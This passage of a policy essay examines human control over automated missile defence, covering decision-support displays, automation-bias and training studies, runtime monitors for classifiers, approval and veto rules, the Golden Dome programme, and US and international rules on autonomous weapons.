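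Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, describe six pairs of officers who used the existing displays in four simulated scenarios, each with 11 to 14 important contacts. Each pair consisted of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons. The pairs made an average of 14 tactically significant errors and took only about half of the actions their rules of engagement required. Most errors were omissions, such as failing to defend the ship against an aircraft within weapons range.

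Hutchins and colleagues trace many of these errors to the limits of memory and attention. To see that an aircraft was descending, an officer had to remember that it had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and subtract its current altitude of 10,000 feet, while keeping track of several other contacts.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues built a prototype display that did this work for the officers (*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, 1996). It drew each aircraft's height and distance over time, with an arrow for climbing or descending, and showed the range of the aircraft's weapons and the ship's. Other panels ranked the most urgent tracks and listed the planned responses that were due. The designers deliberately left the decisions to the officers.

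Eight expert teams tested an earlier, similar version, each running two crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios with the display and two without it. With the display, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, and were significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats. Late in the scenarios, the teams did about equally well with and without it, which may have been because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then.

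The display seems to have saved time, since the teams also exchanged less sensor data by voice. But Morrison and colleagues scored whether teams acted at set times, which doesn't show how many seconds the teams gained. The researchers also couldn't tell which panels helped.

There is less evidence that the display would prevent mistaken shots. One panel listed the assumptions behind the current assessment of a track and the evidence for and against it. Officers rated this panel highly for avoiding friendly fire, but their ratings are opinions and don't measure whether it prevented mistaken shots. They also spent more of their time on the panels they could read quickly.

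The display mainly helps people understand the situation and saves them time. Its height history and arrow would have directly addressed the mistake on Vincennes, but with the faulty inputs on Gettysburg, it could have shown a wrong picture more clearly.

### Explanations, confidence scores and failed sensors

An explanation can help an operator find an error, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021). Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and no more accurate than they were with the advice alone.

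These were civilians doing desk tasks, but the reason may apply to weapons too. If software mistakes a jet for a missile because the jet is descending, "descending" accurately explains the label but provides no new evidence that the label is right. The TADMUS panel was better because it also listed the evidence against the assessment. For example, "Descending, no IFF reply, but slower than any known missile of this type" would give the operator a reason to doubt the label.

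Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that measures such as asking people for their own answer first reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. If an operator needs 5 seconds to form a first judgment, 50 of the 55 seconds remain against one sea-skimming missile, but only 2 of the 7 seconds remain against the faster missile.

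Confidence scores have produced mixed results. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a simulator a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often, and more often reversed a response that wasn't working, than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But in Colcombe's study of warnings about possible collisions between aircraft, a lower alert threshold harmed pilots' performance on other tasks, and splitting the alerts into levels of likelihood did not offset that harm. A score can help someone judge an alert, but too many alerts still take up attention.

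The Gettysburg crew had no warning that a sensor had failed. Such a warning may take only a second or two to read, but it must not depend on the failed equipment to send it. There seems to be no published trial of how many mistaken shots these warnings would prevent, but for Gettysburg they address a known cause more directly than an explanation of the track's label would.

### Retraining Patriot crews

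Training can improve understanding without delaying an engagement, but it takes a long time. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared the time needed to qualify for several similar jobs.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant | About 9 months |
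| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for aircraft between airports | 28 to 40 months |

The Israeli and air traffic figures include time working in a unit or control centre, and the comparison doesn't show that the longer-trained crews catch more errors. But Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become even entry-level experts in a complex activity, and US crews qualified in less than half that time.

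The kind of practice matters too. Much unit training consisted of running a scenario without close supervision. Hawley and colleagues wanted *deliberate practice*, in which an expert watches, explains at once why a decision was good or bad, and has the trainee try again. They also warned that automated equipment can be poor for teaching beginners, who need to see which speeds, heights and signals go together, because the software may filter those details out.

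Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school then built a demonstration course with simulators, new lessons and expert instructors. Soldiers from an operational Patriot unit took it. Hawley reports in Armed Forces Journal that the crews performed well and thought well of the course, but he gives no figures.

Units could later buy the stand-alone simulators, but the Army largely failed to adopt the coaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part. Its personnel system also kept moving people out of posts before they had become competent in them. Around the same time, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Eight years after Hawley's article, the Patriot personnel Drzymala and colleagues interviewed still ranked an incomplete understanding of the system as the greatest danger.

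The Navy also tried to improve decisions through training. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, say that the TADMUS display and training had each improved performance in separate experiments. In 1999 they were testing the two together, with eight six-person teams that would receive both and eight that would receive neither. The full training would have taken about 12.5 hours, so they selected about 5.5 hours of it. That is very short compared with the two years in Hawley's estimate, so it could teach a crew better habits but not replace experience.

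### Practising with automation that fails

Trainers can also make the automation fail on purpose. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process with advice from a computer. Those whose training included rare failures of the advice checked it more thoroughly afterwards, but this did not always stop them from following a wrong diagnosis.

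The system failures simulated in exercises need to vary. If trainers always inject the false ballistic missile from 2003, crews will learn to recognise that fault and may miss others. Hawley and colleagues recommended telling crews how reliable the system is, why it fails and in which situations, so that crews can adjust their trust to the situation, but weren't sure that even well-prepared crews could do this in combat.

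Crews may learn to reject good advice if the software fails far more often in exercises than in service, for example by misidentifying one track in three rather than one in a hundred. Trainers can avoid this by telling crews that the failure rate in exercises is deliberately high, and by scoring them on both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice.

### Army and Navy habits

Kahn and colleagues' *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which has similar modes, to show how an organisation can encourage its members to trust or question a machine.

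Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default and stressed how little time ballistic missiles leave for a decision. This guidance, drill-based training and the system's success in 1991 biased crews towards trusting the software. The Navy gave several qualified sailors the job of identifying a track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. Its training material also warned that IFF equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Navy favoured human decisions and the Army favoured the system's, and that both approaches can fail.

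The contrast is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The Navy training document dates from 1991, so it can't show how the Vincennes crew had trained three years earlier. Aegis ships and Patriot batteries also differ in crew size, equipment and the aircraft around them, so comparing their accidents doesn't isolate the effect of organisational habits.

Two more recent events suggest that the Navy's preference for human decisions isn't enough. In both, people had authority over the machine but lacked the information or understanding to use it well. On USS Gettysburg, many people in the room could question the tactical picture, but the watch crew did not know that the IFF was failing, and nobody corrected the captain in time. General advice that IFF can fail is much less useful than knowing when it has failed. On USS John S. McCain, a backup manual mode that was supposed to give the crew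 more direct control removed a safeguard.

Formal authority can also go unused if junior sailors hesitate to contradict a captain. Hawley and colleagues point to *crew resource management*, which airlines use to teach crews to share information and question one another. A commander could go further and let any operator on watch stop an engagement, but only a designated officer authorise or resume one.

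Stopping the system by mistake may let a missile through. If resolving a doubt takes 10 seconds, a crew with 55 seconds has time to do so, but a crew with 7 does not. For very fast missiles, people need to decide who may stop the system, and for what reason, before a target appears.

### Choosing approval or veto by target

Patriot and Aegis can already be set to require human approval before firing at slow targets and to give operators only a veto over shots at fast ones, which saves time where it is shortest. However, the amount of human checking may then depend on how the software labels the target. In 2003 Patriot labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and a rule allowing automatic fire against such missiles would have removed the human check where it was most needed. Basing the choice on measurements that friendly aircraft can't match would be safer. For example, limiting veto-only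 fire to targets falling faster than 1 km/s would exclude a jet, provided the track was real. The published accident record doesn't show how many mistaken shots such rules have prevented.

### Changing the automation with the workload

Software can also take over more of the work when a crew is overloaded. In the simulation by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, help that depended on the participants' performance worked better than constant help. But measuring performance takes time, and automatic mode changes can weaken the operator's understanding.

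Counting tracks would be faster and more predictable. If a crew needs 10 seconds for each decision and has 55 seconds, the software could offer to take over some targets when more than five arrive. It could announce the change and leave the crew's current target under manual control, so that everyone knows who is handling it. But an enemy who learned the rule could send cheap drones to trigger automatic fire. Requiring the commander to confirm the change would make this harder, but would take a few seconds during a raid.

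### Fixed limits on area, time and target type

A commander who authorises automatic fire in advance can limit it to certain targets, a certain area and a certain period. The crew then has less to supervise, and its mistakes can do harm only within those limits.

If six friendly aircraft an hour cross a sector, ten minutes of automatic fire exposes one on average, and a full day exposes 144. Limiting automatic fire to a set sector and time does not delay shots within those limits, but a missile just outside the sector may get through, and the permission may expire during a raid. A message such as "automatic fire ends in 60 seconds" would give the commander time to renew the permission.

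Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, sees no clear moral difference between choosing one target using data that is certain and defining a group of targets using equally good data. On this view, the quality of the information matters more than how directly the commander is involved in the final shot. But information can become outdated, so a limit on targets set an hour ago may be less well founded than a decision about a target made now. Governments also have to decide whether such limits satisfy their legal duties.

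### Monitors for machine-learning components

A *runtime monitor* is separate software that checks a component while it runs. For a learned classifier, it can compare each track's speed, height and signals with the range engineers tested. If the track falls outside that range, the monitor stops the classifier from authorising a shot and hands the decision to simpler rules or a person.

The monitor's own check takes a fraction of a second, but handing over to a person takes much longer. The monitor helps only if whatever takes over makes fewer mistakes than the classifier would have.

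For example, a classifier might receive 1,000 tracks, 50 of them unlike anything in the tests. If it correctly classifies 98 per cent of the familiar tracks and 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, it makes 39 errors. Suppose a monitor passes 40 of the unfamiliar tracks and 19 familiar ones to people. The classifier then makes about 23 errors on the tracks it still handles. If people judge 85 per cent of their 59 tracks correctly, the total falls to about 31 errors. If they judge only 60 per cent correctly, it rises to about 46, which is more than the classifier makes without the monitor.

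At 10 seconds each, 59 decisions would take almost ten minutes. If several unfamiliar tracks appear together in a 55-second engagement, the crew can't check them all, so the designer still has to choose what happens to the rest.

A monitor can also miss a well-made decoy whose measurements all fall within the tested range. Auto GCAS shows that software can take over safely at a limit, but that limit is the ground, which engineers can map. The limits of what a classifier has learned are much harder to define.

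### Searching for hidden mode changes

Model checking, the method Rushby used on an autopilot, lets engineers search for mode confusion before a weapon enters service. Removing the causes of that confusion from the design makes the system easier to understand and adds no delay in combat.

A missile system with two firing modes, two identification modes, launchers on standby or ready, and a separate safety setting has 16 possible combinations of settings. The operator might believe any of the 16 is active, which gives 256 pairs of actual and believed settings. A computer can check them all almost at once. Engineers would need to repeat the check after each software update. They would also have to update the procedures they assume crews follow, since Hawley found that even a helpful change to Patriot altered how crews used the system and what training they needed.

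Rushby's results don't give a rate of accidents prevented, and model checking can't help with a wrong label if the modes work exactly as the crew expects.

### When a human check makes things worse

Davidovic objects that some weapons may work better without a person approving each target. If so, it is hard to justify the human check on grounds of safety. Let q be the share of the machine's recommendations that are right, c the share of wrong ones that a person corrects, and r the share of right ones that a person wrongly overturns. A human check improves accuracy only if

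(1 − q)c > qr

Suppose a person corrects half of the machine's wrong recommendations and overturns 2 per cent of the right ones. If the machine is right 98 per cent of the time, then out of 100 recommendations the person corrects one error and introduces about two. The check does more harm than good, even before counting shots lost to delay. At these rates, it helps only if the machine's accuracy is below about 96 per cent. If a mistaken shot and a missed missile are not equally bad, the two errors need different weights.

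Davidovic adds that testing can weaken the role of human judgment. Developers test the machine and its operators together. If operators reject correct advice, developers change the display or the training until the operators accept it. After enough changes, the operators may have little real part in the decision. Developers can reduce this problem by including wrong recommendations in the tests and measuring c as well as r, since a display isn't safe if operators accept every recommendation, right or wrong.

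The best reply to the objection is that q is usually unknown before a war. A classifier that makes no errors on 150 test tracks could still have an error rate of up to about 2 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and that limit applies only to tracks like those in the test. A new missile, a jammer or an unexpected mix of aircraft can make the classifier much less accurate. If q falls to 80 per cent and the person performs as before, the check corrects ten errors in every 100 recommendations and introduces fewer than two.

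But the operator may not perform as before. If jamming corrupts the only radar picture, the operator sees the same false track as the software. If c then falls from 50 to 5 per cent, for every 100 recommendations the check corrects one error and still introduces between one and two. Human approval is therefore useful against unknown machine errors mainly when the crew has a source of information unaffected by the same failure and enough time to consult it.

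## Who decides how far missile defence is automated

Governments make choices years before an attack that partly determine whether a crew has the time and the independent information to check a shot. The United States is now making those choices for Golden Dome, a nationwide missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. On 14 September 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, said that control of the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can become more automated as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, compare this range of control to a slider and object that Guetlein did not say who moves it.

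The promise about peacetime is also weaker than it sounds, because a surprise attack begins in peacetime. The slider would still be set to human control when the first missiles were launched. Either people would approve the first shots, or someone would have to raise the level of automation within the first minute or two.

### Golden Dome's design and status

The plan combines satellites that track missiles worldwide, several kinds of interceptor, and a command network that links them. Edwards (2026) reports in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* that Guetlein wants the shield to be "layered, integrated, and automated". By April 2026 his office had finished an initial blueprint and formed a group of companies to build the command network.

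Trump's order called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. The first stage is much narrower. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that by 2028 the Pentagon intends to connect mostly existing weapons to defend against a limited attack by a state such as North Korea and a "decapitation" strike, meaning a surprise attack on US leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add lasers and other technology that isn't ready yet.

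The narrower goal weakens the case for automatic fire in the first stage. A missile from North Korea takes roughly half an hour to reach the US mainland, and satellites can detect its launch in the first minute or so. If only a handful of missiles were coming and the interceptors were based on the ground, people would have minutes to decide. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast would leave much less time, and an attack with hundreds of missiles would leave too little time to decide about each one.

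The interceptors planned for orbit create the most time pressure. The Space Force has signed up 12 companies to build prototypes for up to $3.2 billion. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that all 12 had passed the first round of ground tests. In December, however, The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО* relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other firms from the part of the competition covering interceptor control software. Bloomberg's sources said the firms had done poorly in that first round.

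Funding limits may settle some of these questions before engineers do. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office, without access to the Pentagon's design, estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that met all of Trump's order. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April 2026. The Senate majority leader has indicated that a further $18 billion is unlikely, and Guetlein has said he would abandon the orbiting interceptors if they cost too much.

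Senior officers want artificial intelligence in the command network, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America, has argued for an automated network that responds in milliseconds instead of at human speed (La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*).

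The Defense Innovation Unit's solicitation for missile-tracking software, described earlier, sets a looser limit of five seconds, preferably two. According to Military Times, the project is called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. The software must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes, and send its output to people and directly to other machines. The same product could therefore advise an analyst or feed data to an automatic launch system, and whoever connects it will decide which.

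Gopalaswamy and Dant reviewed the contracts awarded so far and found awards for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rules that connect a sensor to a weapon, a model to rehearse those rules, or a test to prove them. They work in the defence industry and want an independent contractor to integrate the system, which would bring work to firms in their own sector. The competition SpaceX lost did cover control software, which qualifies their finding, but software that can steer an interceptor doesn't determine when the interceptor may be fired.

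### The seconds left in the boost phase

One purpose of an orbiting interceptor is to hit a missile in its *boost phase*, while its motors are still burning. The exhaust is easy to see, and the missile has not yet released warheads or decoys. In a 2003 study of the timing, the American Physical Society, the main association of US physicists, assumed burn times of about 240 seconds for a liquid-fuelled intercontinental missile and about 170 seconds for a solid-fuelled one.

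Satellites can detect a missile once it rises above the clouds, and the defence then has to track it long enough to aim. The study put the earliest useful moment to launch an interceptor at about 65 seconds after ignition for the liquid-fuelled missile and about 45 seconds for the solid-fuelled one, which climbs faster. As in the example of the ship, the remaining time has to cover both the decision and the interceptor's flight.

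The table gives the time left for a decision if the interceptor averages 4 km/s. The last row is for a hypothetical solid-fuelled missile that burns faster than the study's typical one.

| Missile | Interceptor 300 km away | 400 km away | 500 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-fuelled, burns 240 s | 100 s | 75 s | 50 s |
| Solid-fuelled, burns 170 s | 50 s | 25 s | None |
| Fast solid-fuelled, burns 130 s | 10 s | −15 s | −40 s |

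These are upper limits, because the interceptor has to arrive somewhat before the motors burn out. A missile that loses only its last few seconds of thrust can still hit a populated area short of its target.

If a crew needed a minute to phone a senior commander, it could not defend against the solid-fuelled missile at any of these distances. The commander would have to delegate the authority to fire to a crew or to software before the missile was launched.

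More interceptors can allow more time for a decision, because one is then more likely to be close by. Against the 170-second missile, an interceptor that launches at once can reach 500 km. If a person takes 30 seconds to decide, it can reach only 380 km. The number of interceptors needed to cover the same territory varies roughly with the inverse square of the reach, so it rises by a factor of (500/380)², about 1.7. A network of 1,000 would grow to about 1,730. According to the 2003 study, stopping even one missile with a realistic allowance for the decision would take a thousand or more interceptors in orbit. In 2025 the society estimated that stopping ten North Korean solid-fuelled missiles launched together would take about 16,000.

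By the same arithmetic, a five-second software delay would reduce reach by 20 km and require about 9 per cent more interceptors, and a two-second delay would require about 3 per cent more. Cutting a delay from a tenth of a second to a millisecond would make almost no difference, since tracking alone takes 45 seconds. The timeline justifies a demand for fast software and quick decisions, but does not support Piper's figure of milliseconds.

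A designer could also let the software launch and give people a veto during the interceptor's flight. At 400 km the flight lasts 100 seconds, and the crew could call the interceptor off for most of that time. The crew would have the most time against the missiles that were hardest to reach. Each false alarm would use up an interceptor and leave a gap in the network, but would not destroy anything else if the crew called the interceptor off. To do so, the crew would still need evidence that the software lacked.

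### What US rules require

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, took effect in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify those levels, and as Horowitz pointed out, it doesn't require a person in the loop.

Its main control is a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including the supervised systems mentioned earlier that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks. The 2023 text extended the exemption to the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Phalanx clearly falls within the exemption. Golden Dome's space layer would probably need the full review if it could choose and engage targets by itself, because an orbiting interceptor that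 hits a missile over another continent is not local defence. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

The text may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to have been published by the start of December. Just Security argued in July for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

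The Pentagon has already moved towards more automation in another document, a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets, which it approved in April 2026 but hasn't released. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

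The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But Patriot in automatic mode and Phalanx select targets and fire by themselves. The Pentagon's statement can be true only if "AI" excludes the older, rule-based software in such weapons, or if a person switching on the automatic mode counts as the human decision.

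A US law from 1987 raises the same difficulty. Bode and Watts quote it as barring lethal fire by missile defences "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". They apply it to Patriot, but Congress wrote it for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Its wording appears to concern defences against missiles in and just after the boost phase. If so, it is more relevant to Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors than to Patriot. The law was still in the 2012 edition of the US Code.

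Nobody has defined "affirmative human decision". It could mean that a person has to approve each engagement or, more loosely, that a general who moves the slider to automatic has made the decision for every shot that follows. Given the boost-phase times in the table, the stricter reading could rule out many shots at solid-fuelled missiles. Congress could define the term in a sentence. According to El Cronista, a report by its research service on 4 November pointed out that lawmakers could use defence legislation to decide how far the project goes.

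### International rules

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The declaration isn't binding, but its signatories promise, among other measures, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train people to recognise automation bias, test systems for their intended uses throughout their service lives, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

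The last promise is the hardest to keep for a missile shield. Switching off a misbehaving battery is simple when no attack is under way, but doing so during one may let missiles through. An early draft also called for human control over decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out.

The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. On 21 November a review conference in Geneva instead gave a group of government experts two years to work out an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

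CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. Despite this support, one objection is enough to stop a proposal under the consensus rule.

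A treaty might not change missile defence much, even if the experts agree on one. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would not cover systems that shoot at missiles. The ban on unpredictable weapons could matter more, because it is hard to predict how a learned classifier will respond to an unfamiliar missile. In a 2020 paper quoted by Bode and Watts, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban, judged that Iron Dome and Phalanx seem to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control.

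### Has human control become nominal?

Bode and Watts think the campaigners were too lenient. They call human control "meaningless" because operators can't deliberate at the speed at which the systems work, and because each software upgrade has left operators with a little less to do. No government announced this as a policy. In Bode and Watts's account, armed forces got used to it, and their practice now sets a standard for what counts as enough human control while diplomats in Geneva are still debating one.

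Their catalogue of 28 systems gives some figures for the first claim. In automatic mode, many short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly engage a target about six seconds after detecting it. Russia's longer-range S-400 takes 9 to 10 seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. The developers of an Indian ballistic missile defence system have said it is so automated that it may need a person only to abort an interception.

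Bode and Watts acknowledge that they had to rely on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and could rarely learn the rules under which crews operate. Their evidence is good on what the machines make possible and how some accidents happened, but it can't establish how much control crews have in ordinary use. For example, a response time of six seconds shows how fast a system can fire, but not how often crews use it in automatic mode. A crew might run the weapon manually for months and use automatic mode for ten minutes.

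One reply is that people exercise control when they write the rules. Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's Home Front Command, whose radars can set off a public warning within seconds without human approval. Officials wrote the rules beforehand and have rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The example supports rehearsal more than automatic fire, because a false siren sends people to shelters for a few minutes, while a mistaken interception can kill an aircrew. The United States also has no comparable record of real launches at its own territory to learn from.

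Bode and Watts regard human control at the moment of use as decisive and don't accept earlier design as a substitute, since the people who write a rule can't foresee every situation in which it will apply. The Tornado shooting supports them, because the engineers who chose broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles did not have that jet in mind. Davidovic argues that choosing a group of targets is no worse than choosing one if the data are equally good, which supports control through earlier design. The two positions are closest when a rule covers few kinds of object, for a short time, in a place the commander can see.

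Another reply is that requiring a person to decide on each shot will lead to deaths. The example of the ship facing twenty missiles supports this. Gopalaswamy and Dant make the same argument about a large hypersonic missile attack, in which no chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in time.

Their own examples of failure, however, suggest problems other than slow software. In December 2023 drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 nights, and nobody there had the authority to act, which faster software would not have supplied. In January 2024 a drone arrived at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning, and killed three US soldiers. The defenders fired no interceptor. They needed to tell the two drones apart, and a system that fired automatically at unidentified drones might have destroyed the friendly one as well.

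Bode and Watts and their opponents agree that nobody can deliberate about twenty missiles in 55 seconds. Bode and Watts conclude that governments should not build systems that go beyond what an operator can understand and scrutinise, while their opponents conclude that governments should set the rules beforehand and let the machine apply them. The better choice depends on how often a system following those rules would fire at the wrong object in real use, which neither side knows.

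### Who raises the level of automation, and on what evidence

A government could let a senior commander decide the level of automation, leave it to the crew on watch, or have software raise it when certain signs appear. A senior commander sees more of the political situation but may take minutes to reach, while a crew can decide faster but knows less. Software is the fastest, but Gopalaswamy and Dant warn that an enemy may learn which signs change the level and trigger the change on purpose.

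The evidence required to switch a missile defence to automatic matters as much as who makes the decision. Suppose one network of sensors raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. A rule that relied on that network alone would wrongly switch the defence to automatic nearly nine times a year. If two independent networks with that record had to raise alarms within a minute of each other, a false switch would occur about once in 3,400 years.

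Independence is hard to secure, however. In November 1979 NORAD's computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and ended the alert within minutes. Two networks feeding the same computer would not have provided independent evidence, and a rule that relied on the display would have switched the defence to automatic.

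Engineers could settle much of this inexpensively by running each proposed rule on years of recorded sensor data, counting how often it would have raised the automation level, and examining each case. Adding simulated attacks to the recordings would show how many seconds each rule would lose in a real attack. If a two-sensor rule almost never switches falsely and adds a delay of only five seconds, there is little reason to let one sensor trigger the switch. If the delay is 30 seconds against a solid-fuelled missile, a commander would need to raise the level in response to political warning, before any launch.

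### Who may lower it during an attack

If only the commander who raised the level of automation can lower it, a sailor or soldier who sees a friendly aircraft on the screen has to persuade the commander first. Nearly five minutes passed on USS Gettysburg without an order to cease fire. But if anyone on watch can lower the level, one mistaken or panicked operator can leave the defence open to attack, and an enemy may try to send a false order to stop.

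Operators rarely need to stop the whole defence. Suppose 20 missiles arrive over two minutes, one every 6 seconds. A 10-second pause across the whole defence leaves one or two unengaged, and it may then be too late to intercept them. Holding fire on a single track lets one missile through only if the operator's doubt about that track is wrong. It therefore seems reasonable to let any operator hold fire on a single track, and to require more authority for stopping a sector or the whole system.

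The meaning of the order must also be settled beforehand. "Return to manual" could mean only stopping new launches, or also calling off interceptors already in flight. Changing mode during an attack risks the reverse of the Patriot director's mistake in 2003.

Exercises could compare these arrangements if trainers included both friendly aircraft that the software had labelled hostile and false orders to stop. Trainers would need to measure how long a crew takes to get from the first doubt to an effective hold, how many friendly aircraft each arrangement saves, and how many attacking missiles it lets through. An arrangement that saves aircraft only when the crew has a minute to spare would not help against a missile in its boost phase, when the decision may have to stay with whoever set the level of automation.

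### Which targets should always need approval

The case for requiring human approval before firing is clearest for aircraft that may carry people. Software can mislabel these aircraft, as it did the Tornado, so a government can base the requirement on measured speed and height, or require approval for every target that no rule expressly clears for automatic fire.

Golden Dome's targets include rockets that have just been launched, which earlier systems seldom faced. In its first minute or two of flight, a rocket carrying a satellite looks much like a long-range missile. There were about 260 attempted orbital launches worldwide in 2024, and no country has ever attacked the United States with an intercontinental missile, so almost every large rocket that satellites detect is peaceful. At the 2024 launch rate, if the software mistook one launch in 1,000 for an attack and was always set to fire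 automatically, it would shoot at a peaceful rocket about once every four years.

Launch schedules help distinguish peaceful rockets from missiles, because most operators announce launches to warn aircraft and ships, but an enemy could make a false announcement. A rule might require human approval to fire at any single launch from a known space centre, and let the system fire without approval only at several simultaneous launches from places without a space centre. That would protect most peaceful rockets, but the system would not fire automatically at a lone missile launched from a space centre.

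How far to automate firing should depend on how often harmless objects produce the same sensor measurements as attackers. If fewer than one harmless object in a million falls within a firing rule's limits, commanders could justify automatic fire against the class of target it covers. If the figure is one in 1,000, a person should approve the shot, provided that they can find out something the sensors can't. Gopalaswamy and Dant mention that debris can also cause confusion, and launch records alone aren't enough to estimate how often debris would resemble an attacker.

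### How to test for attacks nobody has seen

There have been far too few live tests to establish how often a decision system would make errors. The United States has tried to intercept a target with its ground-based homeland defence only about 20 times since 1999. Even if a system made no errors in 20 trials, its true error rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without an error, and the result would apply only to attacks like those in the trials.

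The flight tests planned for orbiting interceptors in 2027 won't help much either, because they test the motors and guidance but not the choice of what to hit. To earn $126 million, a team has to show that its interceptor can reach a designated point in space.

Simulation can supply thousands of trials, but the people who build it tend to imagine the same attacks as the people who build the defence. It would be better for an independent team to invent attacks that the developers never see, with new decoys, jamming and combinations of civilian traffic. Testers could then measure how much worse the system performs against these attacks than against the ones the developers knew. If the drop stays small across tests by successive independent teams, commanders have some reason to trust the system against unfamiliar attacks. A large drop would be a reason to restrict automatic fire to physical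 limits that don't depend on recognising the weapon.

Current policy favours speed over this kind of patience, at least for drones. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to reuse other services' test results and to grant interim approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk. Commanders must weigh the dangers of both delay and use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo concerns how quickly counter-drone weapons reach units and doesn't change the rules for firing them. Counting delay as a risk is sensible, because units without defences also lose people. But test results from one base may not apply to another with different aircraft overhead, and an interim approval can stay in force even if the follow-up study is never done.

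Another option is to run the software beside human crews for a year or more without connecting it to any launcher. This would show how often it would have fired in peacetime. But a year without false alarms would be almost no evidence of how the software would behave in a war, when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

### How to limit escalation after a mistaken shot

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at bases housing US troops a few hours earlier and expected a counterattack. According to Iran's investigators, the crew had failed to realign its radar after moving, mistook the airliner for an incoming missile, and fired without the command-centre approval that procedure required. Iran denied responsibility for three days, which made a dangerous week worse.

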